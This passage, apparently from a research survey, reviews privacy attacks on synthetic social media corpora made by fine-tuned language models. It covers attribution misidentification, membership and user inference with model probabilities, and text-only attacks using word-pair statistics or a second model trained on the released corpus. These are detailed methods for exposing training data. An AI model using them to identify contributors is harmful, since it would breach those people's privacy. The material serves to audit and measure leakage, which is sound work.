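These mistakes affect some people much more than others. In *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025) counted how often each candidate appeared in the top ten for randomly chosen searches, and compared the count with what a random ranking would give. Among 111,396 Reddit users, LUAR put 4,290 people in the top ten more than twice as often as expected. The worst-affected person appeared almost ten times as often as expected with LUAR, and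 39 times as often with SBERT, an embedding made for comparing meaning. An accurate model can still be unfair, as LUAR was one of the two best of the five models at finding bloggers but the second most unfair to them.

People whose embeddings lay close to the average of all candidates, probably those who write in an unremarkable way, were most at risk of being wrongly identified as the writers of other people's posts. With LUAR, they were also harder to link to their own texts.

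Pooling posts does not correct this kind of error. In the example with 250 candidates, suppose one rival writes so much like the true author that the author's average lead is only 0.1 points per post, with the same random variation as before. After 16 posts, the rival still scores higher about 34% of the time. By then both are far ahead of almost everyone else, so if the rival wins, the attacker has a confident match with the wrong person.

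AAST may make such errors more common, because its crowd term moves each bundle towards the eight most similar users. The better the defence works, the more often an attacker will name one of those users instead. Ma and colleagues warn of this but did not measure it. They advise publishers to monitor whether false matches concentrate on particular people, and to take extra care when the group is small or sensitive.

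In a corpus about poverty, a false match could label someone who has never written about money as being in debt. Bao and Carpuat point out that the danger is greatest when the people using an attribution tool don't know that a rewriter has altered the text. These users have seen the tool succeed on ordinary posts and have no reason to doubt its answer. A publisher can reduce this risk by labelling every post as synthetic, though the label may disappear once someone copies a post elsewhere.

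## Testing whether a person's posts trained a model

The attacks described so far use released posts. If the publisher also puts the fine-tuned generator online, an attacker can see the probability it assigns to any text they choose. They can use these probabilities to test whether a person's posts were in the training data, without tracing any synthetic post.

The probabilities are often easy to get. Anyone can compute them by running a model with downloadable weights, and some standard software for serving models online returns them on request. The attack doesn't apply if the publisher only prompted an off-the-shelf model, without training it on the posts.

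### Comparing two models on one text

Training on a text raises the probability that the model gives it. But a high probability proves little by itself, since any model finds "happy birthday, have a great day" likely. The attacker therefore needs a reference model that did not train on the text, usually the original model before fine-tuning. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$S(x)=\frac{\log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{n}.$$

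Suppose a twelve-token complaint about a tram has a log-probability of −48 under the reference model and −42 after fine-tuning. Its score is 6/12 = 0.5. A ten-token birthday message goes from −15 to −14 and scores 0.1. The birthday message is far more probable under both models, but the complaint's log-probability rose more per token, so the complaint is more likely to have been in the fine-tuning data.

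Fine-tuning a model on tweets also improves its predictions of tweets it never saw, so a gain on a person's posts doesn't prove that the model trained on them. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 10,000 educational texts and compared them with 10,000 similar texts that it had not trained on. The average gain per token was 0.393 for the training texts and 0.331 for the others. The largest gains came from technical terms, which improved about equally in both groups, so a few such words can hide the small difference that training on a text makes.

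Their attack avoids this by sliding windows of various lengths along the text and counting how often the fine-tuned model does better than the reference model, regardless of the margin. Across eleven datasets, it had an average AUC of 0.839 and caught 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, while the best of thirteen older attacks reached 0.754 and 5.2%. Six of the datasets were machine-written lessons, stories and similar texts, so these averages may not carry over to tweets.

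### How reliable the tests are

Many earlier evaluations used old texts as members and texts from after the model's training cutoff as non-members. An attack could then score well just by telling old texts from new ones. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMO-DETECT*, removed most such differences between the two groups using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and quality where they could, until a classifier that saw only the words did no better than guessing. The best of the 18 attacks they then tried had an average AUC of 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, some attacks' AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

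To find out whether the attacks were weak or the models leaked little, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models from scratch. For each text, they could then compare models trained on it with models that were not. Few real attackers could afford this, yet the AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models made one pass over a large dataset, as is usual in pre-training.

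Training a small model with two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a small collection (Chen's team made three), so a model fine-tuned on a few hundred people's posts probably leaks more than these pre-trained models did.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closest to a controlled trial by repeating a late stage of OLMo 2's training with their own documents added. For each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, a coin flip decided which one to include. The reference was the official run, which used the same data without these additions. For new documents that appeared once in training, the AUC was 0.767, but the attack detected only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. An outsider would not have a reference that matched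 so closely. With the published model from before that stage as the reference, the AUC fell to 0.603.

Precision falls when few of the candidates are members, as it does with an open list of candidates. With the perfect reference, 79% of accusations were correct when half the candidates were members, but fewer than 1% were correct when only one candidate in 500 was.

Two of their results are more worrying for social media. Posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange were much easier to detect than scientific papers. When the researchers set a separate threshold from unused Stack Exchange posts, the attack caught 52% of members at a 1% false positive rate, though again with the perfect reference. The attack also caught 79% of the papers that they inserted eight times. Someone who posts the same advertisement every week may be similarly exposed.

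Pooling helps here too. Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 20 members with groups of 20 non-members and got an AUC of 0.99 with the perfect reference. With the published model as the reference, the AUC was 0.77 for groups of ten.

### Why machine-written non-members mislead

All these tests need texts that resemble the model's training data but were not part of it. Such texts are hard to find, so some researchers have had a language model write them. In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) show that this can badly distort the results. They attacked GPT-Neo 2.7B, an openly documented model, using Wikipedia texts that were in its training data and others that were not. A simple attack based on the model's probabilities had an AUC of 0.66. They then replaced each text from outside the training data with a continuation that Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote from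 its first 30 tokens, and the AUC fell to 0.20. This means the attack scored a machine-written text as more likely to be training data than a real training text 80% of the time.

Language models write by choosing probable words, and words that are probable under one model tend to be probable under others. An attack that looks for unusually probable text therefore picks out machine writing, whether or not the model being tested trained on it.

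The error can also make an attack look stronger than it is. On scientific papers, the comparison with a reference model scored 0.89 to 0.92 when Llama models or GPT-3.5 had written the non-members, but no attack in the study exceeded 0.79 when humans had written them. A publisher using this flawed test could therefore conclude that a generator leaks almost nothing or almost everything, depending on the attack.

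A publisher of synthetic posts is especially likely to make the mistake of using machine-written posts as non-members, because it has thousands of them. The generator's own output is the worst choice. When GPT-Neo wrote the Wikipedia non-members for an attack on itself, comparing it with a reference model gave an AUC of 0.06. It is safer to hold back some real posts before training and use those as the non-members.

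*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a partial remedy. It keeps the machine-written non-members but first measures how well a classifier can separate the two groups from the text alone. For a collection by a single author, the classifier's AUC was 0.54. Adding signals from the model being tested raised the AUC to between 0.56 and 0.57 if that model had trained on the collection, and left it at about 0.54 if it had not. This comparison removes the effect of machine writing, but the remaining difference is only 0.02 to 0.03.

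### From one text to one person

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, took a first step towards user inference by testing whether a model was trained on a person's writing, rather than on a particular text. They trained several imitations of the target model on other people's writing, so they knew whose texts each imitation was trained on. They then used these imitations to train a classifier to detect whether a person's texts were in a model's training data. The classifier relied on models ranking rare words higher in contexts that appeared in training. Its AUC was close to 0.9 for a word-prediction model trained on texts from over 4,000 Reddit users.

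But they queried the model with the person's own training texts, which makes the problem much easier. Training many imitations of a large language model also takes too much computation.

Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, removed both requirements. Their attacker holds $m$ fresh texts by the person, none of them in the training data, and averages the log-likelihood ratio over them:

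$$\hat T=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i)}.$$

If the average is above a threshold, the attacker concludes that the person's posts were used to train the model. The test works when fine-tuning on someone's old posts also improves the model's predictions of their other posts, because the two sets share topics, phrases and habits.

### Whom the attack can find

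To see what determines the score, Kandpal and colleagues assume that the fine-tuned model reproduces the mixture of everyone's writing exactly, and that the reference model reproduces the same mixture without this person, $u$. Let $\alpha$ be the person's share of the training data, and $r(x)$ the number of times likelier a text $x$ is to come from this person than from the others. The fine-tuned model then gives $x$ a probability $1-\alpha+\alpha\,r(x)$ times as high as the reference does. The average score $\bar T$ is the average logarithm of that factor over the person's texts, and it lies between two limits:

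$$\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(u,\text{others})<\bar T\le\alpha\,\chi^2(u,\text{others}).$$

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log r(x)$ over the person's texts, and $\chi^2$ is the average of $r(x)$ minus one. Both are zero if the person writes exactly like everyone else. The lower limit comes from dropping the others' contribution, $1-\alpha$, and the upper limit comes from $\log(1+t) \le t$. A person is therefore easier to detect if they supplied more of the data or write more distinctively.

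The team's Reddit collection had 5,194 users, half of whom supplied the training data. The average user among these 2,597 has $\alpha$ = 0.0385% and $\log\alpha$ = −7.86. Suppose this user writes only about a hobby that makes up 1% of other people's comments, and otherwise writes as they do. Then $r$ is 100 for each of the user's comments. The table compares this user with the most prolific user in the collection, assuming that user was in the training half, and with an average user whose comments each have $r$ = 10,000.

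| User | Share of data | $r$ | Lower limit | Average score | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with a hobby | 0.0385% | 100 | −3.26 | 0.037 | 0.038 |
| Most prolific, same hobby | 0.38% | 100 | −0.96 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Average, very distinctive | 0.0385% | 10,000 | 1.35 | 1.58 | 3.85 |

The first user's comments become less than 4% more probable, a change that ordinary variation between comments would easily hide. The third user's comments become nearly five times as probable. The lower limit is informative only when $r$ typically exceeds $1/\alpha$, which is 2,597.

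A large $r$ is also harder to get from a short post. For $r$ to reach 2,597, each token in a 250-token comment need only be about 3% more likely in this person's writing than in the others', but each token in a 20-token tweet would have to be 48% more likely. Kandpal and colleagues removed all Reddit comments shorter than 250 tokens, so their attack would probably do worse on most social media posts than it did in their experiments.

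### Results on emails, news and Reddit

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-Neo models, mainly one with 125 million parameters, on three collections. In each collection, half of the users supplied the training data. They kept back 10% of every user's texts for the attacker and used the original GPT-Neo as the reference model. In the news collection, a "user" is a website.

| Collection | Users | Median texts per user | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
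|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 136 | 279 | 0.88 | 4.4% | 27.9% |
| News sites | 2,839 | 87 | 0.66 | 4.3% | 11.0% |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 | 144 | 0.56 | 1.5% | 7.1% |

The order fits the formula, since each Enron employee supplied a large share of a small collection, while each Reddit user supplied a tiny share. Emails also contain names and signatures. In a smaller Reddit collection with 2,774 users, the AUC was 0.60.

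During fine-tuning, the model kept improving on unseen texts by people in the training data while getting worse on texts by everyone else, so it was overfitting to the people as well as to their posts. On the news sites, a model ten times larger gave almost the same AUC. Using OpenAI's GPT-2 as the reference instead of the original GPT-Neo lowered the Enron AUC from 0.88 to 0.74 but left the news result unchanged.

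On the news sites, the attack reached an AUC of 0.62 with one article and only 0.68 with fifty. As in attribution, averaging over more texts can't correct for people who write alike, so a non-participant who writes like the participants still gets a high score.

Average results also understate the risk to the most exposed people. To imitate people with habitual phrases, the researchers took a short string from one of each user's texts and inserted it into all of that user's other texts. A ten-token string raised the Reddit AUC from 0.56 to 0.65, and a five-token string raised the news AUC from 0.63 to 0.69. Many social media users repeat a sign-off, a slogan or a row of hashtags in every post. The influencers in Tari and Iamnitchi's collection repeat their own hashtags, so they may be easier to detect than the Reddit users were.

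### What an AUC of 0.56 means for one person

An AUC of 0.56 is only slightly better than guessing, and the attacker must choose a threshold to accuse anyone. At the threshold where the attacker wrongly accuses 5% of non-participants, the Reddit attack correctly identifies 7.1% of participants, so participants are only 1.4 times as likely to be accused as non-participants.

If the attacker already thought there was a 50% chance that someone took part, an accusation raises it to 59%. If only one suspect in a hundred took part, 1.4% of accusations are correct. A score below the threshold lowers a 50% chance only to just over 49%. This evidence is too weak for anyone to responsibly say that a particular Reddit user's comments were in the training data. For an Enron employee, an accusation at the same threshold would raise a 50% chance to about 85%, though this figure is rough because it is based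 on only 136 people.

A person can also score high without having contributed any posts. Banaei and colleagues inserted mostly text from scientific papers, and the model also got better at similar papers that were not in its training data. That shared gain was almost twice the extra gain from inserting a particular paper. In a corpus of posts about poverty, someone who writes about debt but never contributed could score higher than a participant who mostly writes about football.

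### Later attacks on users

In *Source-balanced Capped Fisher*, Liu, Zou and Zhu (2026) propose a way to decide from scores whether to accuse a person of having taken part. They first collect texts by people who certainly did not take part. For each of the suspect's texts, they calculate how often texts by these non-participants score at least as high, and they cap the weight of very rare results so that a single odd comment can't determine the result. They then rank the suspect's combined score against those of a second group of non-participants. If the suspect resembles that group, the chance of a false accusation stays below the limit the attacker sets.

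On Reddit, with 16 fresh comments per account, this method had an AUC of 0.646, while averaging the scores, much as Kandpal and colleagues did, had an AUC of 0.644. Three years of work on combining the scores therefore seems to have improved results on Reddit very little. The best three methods caught 9% to 11% of participants at a 5% false positive rate. These figures are better than the 2023 results, but the accounts, comments and training data were different, and Liu and colleagues found that dividing each score by the length of the text helped every method.

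It is also hard to find people whose posts were certainly not used in training. Liu and colleagues suggest using accounts created after the training. But those accounts discuss later events, so the test could end up distinguishing old texts from new ones instead of participants from non-participants. They leave the problem of mismatched groups to future work.

Their models were again GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, released in 2021. No published study appears to have tested user inference with fresh social media posts on a generator of the size in use now. The news result suggests that model size matters little, but it comes from comparing only two small models.

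*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) tests whether a model's training data covered a named person or organisation by questioning the model about them. The best AUC was 0.97, and people were easier to detect than organisations. But the method detects what a model has learned about someone, so it would probably find little about a pseudonymous user whom nobody writes about.

Assuming that an attacker has only fresh text may understate the danger for public posts. An attacker who has scraped a platform may well have the same posts the publisher used, and could then pool membership scores over them, as Banaei and colleagues did. Song and Shmatikov had the exact texts and reached about 0.9 with thousands of Reddit users, though on a much older kind of model. A publisher who tests a generator only with fresh posts would miss this kind of attack.

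## Detecting training posts from the synthetic corpus alone

A publisher can keep the generator private and release only the synthetic posts. Outsiders then can't look up the probability the model gives a particular post, so the tests in the previous section don't work directly. But training on a post very slightly changes what the model writes, and some of that change appears in the released corpus.

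Meeus and colleagues built a membership test that looks for this shift.

### Counting word pairs

The researchers ran the experiment on two collections, one of 43,296 sentences from film reviews and one of 120,000 news articles. For each collection they prepared 1,000 extra texts as canaries and added about 500 of them to the training data, with twelve copies of each.

They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with downloadable weights, with one pass over the data. They prompted it with phrases such as "This is a sentence with a positive sentiment:" to generate as many records as the original collection. The output was good enough to be worth releasing. In a run without canaries, a classifier trained only on synthetic reviews labelled 91.5% of real reviews correctly, compared with 92.3% for one trained on real reviews.

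The attacker counts how often each pair of neighbouring words occurs in the synthetic corpus. These counts make a very simple language model, which predicts each word from the one before it:

$$P(w_j\mid w_{j-1})=\frac{C(w_{j-1},w_j)+1}{C(w_{j-1})+V}.$$

$C$ is the number of times a word or pair occurs, and $V$ is the number of distinct words in the corpus. Adding 1 to every pair count (Laplace smoothing) prevents a single unseen pair from making the probability of the whole text zero. The attacker multiplies the probabilities of all the pairs in a text to get the text's score, $\alpha$.

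Suppose the text is "the 14 is late again" and the released corpus has 5,000 distinct words. All the counts below are invented.

| Pair | Count of first word | Count of pair | Smoothed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 14 | 15,000 | 19 | 20/20,000 = 0.001 |
| 14 is | 120 | 15 | 16/5,120 = 0.003125 |
| is late | 5,000 | 39 | 40/10,000 = 0.004 |
| late again | 250 | 41 | 42/5,250 = 0.008 |

The product is $1\times10^{-10}$. Rare pairs affect this score most. Ten fewer occurrences of "the 14" would have halved it, while ten fewer of "is late" would have lowered it by only a quarter.

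As with model access, the score needs a reference. Meeus and colleagues therefore trained four reference generators, two with the text and two without, and had each write its own synthetic corpus. The final score is

$$\beta=\frac{\alpha}{\tfrac14\left(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4\right)}.$$

If the two reference corpora from generators trained on the tram post give the post 0.9 and 0.7 (times $10^{-10}$) and the other two give it 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the released corpus scores 2. If the released corpus had given the post only 0.2, the score would be 0.4, and the attacker would conclude that the post was probably not in the training data.

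The attacker in this experiment sees only the synthetic text, but uses reference generators trained on the same private records as the real one, with the same settings, prompts and sampling method. An outsider would rarely have any of this. Meeus and colleagues accept the assumption because they are auditing the generator to measure how bad the leak could be.

### How many texts the attack caught

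The table gives the AUC for four attacks and, for two of them, the share of canaries detected at a 1% false positive rate. The canaries were either real records the researchers had held back or texts Mistral had written to be unusual. In two versions, the unusual texts also had a label that no real record had.

| Canaries | AUC, model access | AUC, word pairs | AUC, shared words | AUC, embeddings | Caught, model access | Caught, word pairs |
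|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, genuine | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.586 | 14.8% | 10.4% |
| Reviews, unusual | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.547 | 0.530 | 97.2% | 4.2% |
| Reviews, unusual, own label | 0.999 | 0.682 | 0.552 | 0.539 | 96.8% | 5.7% |
| News, genuine | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 | 0.565 | 94.1% | 5.0% |
| News, unusual | 0.996 | 0.654 | 0.552 | 0.506 | 95.5% | 4.9% |
| News, unusual, own label | 0.999 | 0.672 | 0.560 | 0.525 | 99.0% | 5.3% |

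The word-pair attack did better than guessing in every case but usually far worse than an attacker with model access. The gap was much smaller for genuine review sentences at the strict threshold, where an attacker with model access identified 14.8% of the training sentences and the word-pair attack identified 10.4% from the released text alone. Withholding the model therefore protected few of the sentences that an attacker could identify with confidence.

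The two weaker attacks find the 25 synthetic records most similar to the canary, either by the share of words in common or by comparing embeddings, and average their similarity. The low scores of these attacks suggest that the generator rarely wrote a recognisable version of a canary. The word-pair attack does better because it adds up traces from the whole corpus. It also improved when the generator wrote more records, while the similarity attacks gained little, so releasing fewer posts gives an attacker using word pairs less evidence.

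The researchers also measured the gap by varying the number of copies of a text. Sixteen copies made a text about as vulnerable to the word-pair attack as two copies made it to an attacker with the model, or as one copy did if the attacker could tolerate only a few false accusations.

The canaries were also long, at 30 or 50 words, while the synthetic review sentences averaged about 16. A 50-word text gives the attacker 49 pairs to score, and a 14-word caption gives 13, so a short post would probably be harder to detect under the same conditions.

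### Why the strangest texts leak less

When an attacker can query the model, unusual texts are the easiest to detect, because the model can't predict them from general knowledge and has to memorise them. Meeus and colleagues measured unusualness by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each word. With model access, the AUC kept rising with perplexity, up to random strings of tokens. With only the synthetic text, it rose at first and then fell back to 0.5.

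The difference comes from who supplies the beginning of the text. An attacker with access to the model feeds in the canary word by word and reads the probability of each next word, so any memorised continuation shows up in those probabilities. The generator making a corpus starts from "This is a sentence with a positive sentiment:" and writes something like a film review. It almost never writes the opening of a random string, so it rarely gets to the rest.

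The team used this to design a canary that starts normally and ends strangely. With 30 words of a genuine review followed by 20 unusual words, the word-pair attack had an AUC of 0.760, compared with 0.673 for 50 unusual words and 0.741 for genuine text, at the same perplexity. The gain is modest and irregular, although Ponomareva and colleagues describe this design in their guide as the answer to the problem. On news, canaries with ten genuine words did worse than canaries with none. At a 1% false positive rate, the mixed canaries did not perform best on either collection.

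The traces that training posts leave in synthetic text are short. The researchers trained on 16 copies of each 50-word canary, then counted how many of the canaries' word sequences appeared in synthetic corpora of about 685,000 words.

| Length of sequence | Number in each canary | Found, if trained on it | Found, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 49 | 29.6 | 28.0 |
| 4 words | 47 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
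| 8 words | 43 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Training on a text sixteen times added less than one four-word sequence on average, and most of the sequences that appeared were common phrases that the generator would have written anyway. Long copies are rare because the generator has to pick every word in turn. If training gave each next word of a canary a one-in-five chance, the generator would complete a given pair one time in five after writing its first word, but a given four-word sequence only one time in 125. This is also why the attack worked best with pairs. On the reviews, single words gave an AUC of 0.415, pairs 0.616, and four-word sequences 0.530.

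A publisher who deletes every synthetic post that shares a long phrase with a source post would therefore leave most of this signal in place.

The canary that the attack identified most confidently was a film review whose machine-written ending repeated "Embed from Getty Images", a standard line that websites print under photographs. The phrase appeared in the released corpus, and the longest string copied from the review was 52 of its 296 characters. None of the four reference corpora contained the phrase, although two of their generators had trained on the same review. Whether a memorised phrase appears in a generated corpus is partly luck, so a publisher who generates one test corpus and finds no copied phrases can't be sure the next one will have none.

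A second example shows why the references are useful. One canary mentioned the film *The Sum of All Fears*, and the title appeared in all five corpora, including those whose generators had never trained on the canary. An attacker who only searched for matching strings would have wrongly accused the canary's author.

Auditing the model doesn't identify which texts the synthetic corpus exposes. The same canaries' scores under the attack on the model and the attack on the corpus had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.23. Some texts that were safe from an attacker with access to the model were among the more exposed in the corpus.

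### Training a second model on the corpus

A text can influence a generator without any of its word pairs becoming more common. For example, training on a complaint about tram line 14 might make the generator write a little more about delays, timetables and wet platforms. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (June 2026), Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google collect these scattered traces by fine-tuning a second language model on the synthetic corpus. They then attack that model because they can't access the generator.

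The second model replaces the word-pair counts. The attacker runs the likelihood-ratio test from the previous section on this model, using the same model before fine-tuning as the reference.

The private data was the Enron email collection, about 466,000 emails after the researchers set some aside for testing. They prepared 6,000 canaries of each type, put 3,000 into the training data ten times each, and held out the other 3,000 for comparison. The copies replaced 6.4% of the emails. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on this data, used it to generate 100,000 synthetic emails, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma 3 12B on those for five passes. They scored only the first 60 tokens of each canary.

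The researchers generated most canaries by asking Gemma itself for a realistic internal email at an American energy company around the year 2000, at different temperatures. At 0.8 the emails were plausible, at 2 they began normally and drifted into nonsense, and at 3 they were mostly gibberish. The table compares the two text-only attacks. Random guessing would catch 1% and 10%.

| Canaries | Copies | Word pairs, at 1% false positives | Second model, at 1% | Word pairs, at 10% | Second model, at 10% |
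|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine Enron emails | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% | 31.5% |
| Genuine opening, unusual ending | 10 | 1.8% | 17.2% | 13.7% | 39.4% |
| Gemma emails, temperature 0.8 | 10 | 1.2% | 17.2% | 10.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemma emails, temperature 2 | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% | 11.2% | 64.5% |
| Gemma emails, temperature 3 | 10 | 1.5% | 24.3% | 10.7% | 52.9% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 10.9% | 17.1% |
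| Genuine opening, unusual ending | 3 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemma emails, temperature 0.8 | 3 | 1.1% | 2.8% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| Gemma emails, temperature 2 | 3 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 14.3% |

With ten copies, the second model detected between 12% and 33% of every kind of canary except random tokens, while the word-pair attack did barely better than guessing. The paper's main measure, $\mu$, is roughly the number of standard deviations between the scores of seen and unseen texts at the attacker's best threshold. When $\mu$ is 1.35, an attacker can detect 75% of seen texts while wrongly flagging 25% of unseen ones. The second model reached a $\mu$ of 1.4 to 2.5 on everything but random tokens, and the word-pair attack never exceeded 0.27.

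The comparison puts the word-pair attack at a disadvantage, however. Mitchell and colleagues ran it without the reference corpora that Meeus and colleagues used, so it had no correction for texts that are probable whether or not they were in the training data. The attack with the second model corrects for this by subtracting the base model's score. Mitchell and colleagues point out that references would strengthen both attacks. They also report the highest $\mu$ that the second model reached during training, but a real attacker would not know when to stop. These advantages probably don't account for the whole gap, but they make it look wider than it is.

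The canaries may also have been easier to trace than ordinary emails because they all had the same placeholder in the subject line, where real emails had real subjects. The generator could have learned to write that placeholder and follow it with something from a canary. In experiments by Meeus and colleagues, giving the canaries their own label raised the AUC on reviews from 0.62 to 0.68.

The paper's pseudocode passes the canaries to the step that trains the second model, which would make the test circular. This must be a mistake, because a model trained directly on the canaries would have detected nearly all of them, even with three copies of each.

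With three copies of each canary, the second model detected at most 2.8% of them at a 1% false positive rate. The paper gives no text-only figures for canaries that occurred only once, as most posts do. The result at ten copies is closer to the case of a post that many other users copied word for word.

Attackers with access to the generator still do much better. With ten copies, the model attack perfectly separated the most unusual Gemma-written canaries from unseen ones, while the best text-only attack had a true positive rate of 32.7% at a 1% false positive rate. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that keeping the model private gives substantial protection, at least with ten copies and 100,000 synthetic emails. They did not vary the corpus size, and they started the second model from the same base model as the generator. An attacker who doesn't know which model the publisher used might do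 worse.

The attack is affordable for a company but not for a casual snooper. Training the second model took four hours on 32 of Google's TPU chips, the same amount of computation as the original fine-tuning.

### Recovering the end of a text

The second model can also reproduce part of what the generator trained on. Mitchell and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of each canary and had it generate the next ten, choosing the most probable token each time. They counted the endings that matched the real one exactly or within five edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one token. Some endings are easy to guess from the opening tokens, so they subtracted the number of matches among the 3,000 unseen canaries.

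The second model completed noticeably more of the seen texts than of the unseen ones. Mitchell and colleagues give the counts only in a chart, but they treat the result as evidence of a real risk to private data even when a publisher releases just the generated text.

Plausible emails, generated at temperature 0.8, were the easiest to complete, although stranger ones were easier to detect. Always choosing the most probable token can reproduce an ending only if every token in it is the most probable one. One odd word is enough to make the completion diverge, but it also makes the text stand out in a membership test.

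This attack doesn't fit most social media posts. Fifty tokens is about 35 to 40 English words, which is longer than a typical caption in Tari and Iamnitchi's influencer collection. An attacker who knows the first fifty tokens of a short post therefore already knows all of it. The attack is more realistic for long Reddit posts, especially if someone has quoted the opening elsewhere and the author has since deleted the original. Nobody appears to have tested completion from a much shorter opening.

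### Real posts that occur only once

Both teams planted texts, repeated them, and used reviews, news or emails. The later *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) instead tested real records that appeared once in the training data. One of its four collections is 5,102 social media posts about the side effects of medicines, with a median length of 12 words.

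In each of 100 trials, the researchers drew a set of training posts, tossed a coin to decide whether to include one particular post, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the set and generated a synthetic corpus. Their weakest attacker has only that post and the corpus. It searches the corpus for the 50 synthetic posts most relevant to the real one and measures the overlap with methods such as the longest shared string, shared names and numbers, and a word-pair model built only from those 50 posts. These and several embedding measures give 32 scores.

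The best of these attacks had an AUC of 0.79. It identified 46% of members while wrongly flagging at most 5% of non-members, although the posts were very short and each appeared only once in the generator's training set. When Sun and colleagues ran the attack by Meeus and colleagues on the same releases, its best variant had an AUC of 0.63 and identified 21% of members.

These rates are higher than those for canaries with twelve copies, probably because the two teams trained their generators differently. Meeus and colleagues adjusted a small set of extra weights in one pass over tens of thousands of records. Sun and colleagues trained on much smaller collections, apparently with ten passes over each. The number of copies seems to matter less than how intensively the publisher trains the model, so a publisher who fine-tunes for many passes on a few thousand posts should expect more leakage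 than the canary rates imply.

The researchers picked the best of 32 scores after seeing which one worked, but a real attacker would have to choose in advance. To check whether this mattered, they trained a classifier to combine the scores without access to the trials it was tested on. It still had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.79 on the three collections that leaked most, including the medicine posts. The number of trials is also small, and the 46% is based on only about 50 members.

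A post flagged at this threshold would be a training post 90% of the time if half of the suspected posts were in the training data, but only 8% of the time if one in a hundred were.

Unusual posts were not more exposed than ordinary ones in this study. Sun and colleagues chose their main targets because the posts lay far from the rest in an embedding space. When they repeated the test with randomly chosen posts, the AUC was 0.80. They also checked whether a post's length, unusualness, similarity to other posts, rare phrases, or names and numbers predicted how much it leaked. None did reliably, and the posts that leaked most differed from one kind of generator to another. Each group had only 16 to 71 records, so the researchers could have missed a weak relationship. Still, a publisher probably can't make a release safe by finding and removing the few riskiest posts.

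The attacker gained little from extra knowledge. Giving the attacker real posts from the same source raised the best AUC by an average of 0.009 across all settings, and letting the attacker run the same generator didn't raise it at all. This weakens one objection to the text-only results, that no outsider would have the reference generators Meeus and colleagues assumed.

How the publisher made the corpus mattered much more. Sun and colleagues also tried Aug-PE, which prompts a language model for new posts and keeps those that best match statistics of the real collection, without training on the posts. For an attacker with only the corpus, the best AUC on the medicine posts was 0.59. With about 50 members, the AUC of an uninformative score is often about 0.05 away from 0.5, so the best of 32 scores could reach 0.59 by chance. The leak the researchers could clearly measure came from fine-tuning.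 They did not test pasting real posts into a prompt, where the main concern would be the copying that Gupta and Ishihara found in Gemini's reviews.

Public posts raise a further problem because the base model may have trained on them before the publisher fine-tuned it. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark by largely the same group, estimated that 9.5% of the medicine posts also appear in a public web collection similar to those used to train language models, even though researchers need permission to get the dataset. Datasets with more overlap tended to be easier to attack. The group suggests that fine-tuning may more readily reinforce posts the model has already seen. If so, posts from a public platform could leak more than private emails, but the comparison covers only a handful of datasets that differ in many other ways.

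### From single posts to whole people

Every attack in this section so far tests one exact text, while user inference would need only a person's other posts.

*Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) appears to be the only work so far that aims a text-only attack at individual users. The attack uses the released corpus and a sample of real records that the auditor kept out of training. In the paper's example, if a record contains an email address that is rare in the real data and also appears in the synthetic corpus, the attacker infers that the record was in the training data. The held-out sample shows how often such matches happen by chance. Suppose an auditor has equal numbers of training and held-out records and finds ten matches, nine of them with training records. If the corpus leaked nothing, nine or more of the ten matches would be with training records about 1% of the time.

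On social media, the rare string could be a small shop's handle, a pet's name or a slogan. An attacker can often use a search engine to check that it is rare. The attack works only if the generator copied the string, and it reveals nothing about people whose posts contain no such string.

A more general attack would combine two existing methods. The attacker would train a second model on the released corpus, as Mitchell and colleagues did, and average its scores over many fresh posts by one person, as Kandpal and colleagues did with direct access to the generator. No published study appears to have tried this on a synthetic corpus.

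An attack that sees only the synthetic corpus would probably do little better than guessing when the training collection is large. Kandpal's attack on Reddit users had an AUC of only 0.56, even with full access to the model's probabilities. Meeus and colleagues observe that anyone who can query the generator can also have it write a corpus to study. The best text-only attack therefore can't beat the best attack with model access. Text-only attacks might do better on small collections. Kandpal's attack reached 0.88 on 136 Enron employees, so more of the signal could remain in the synthetic text.

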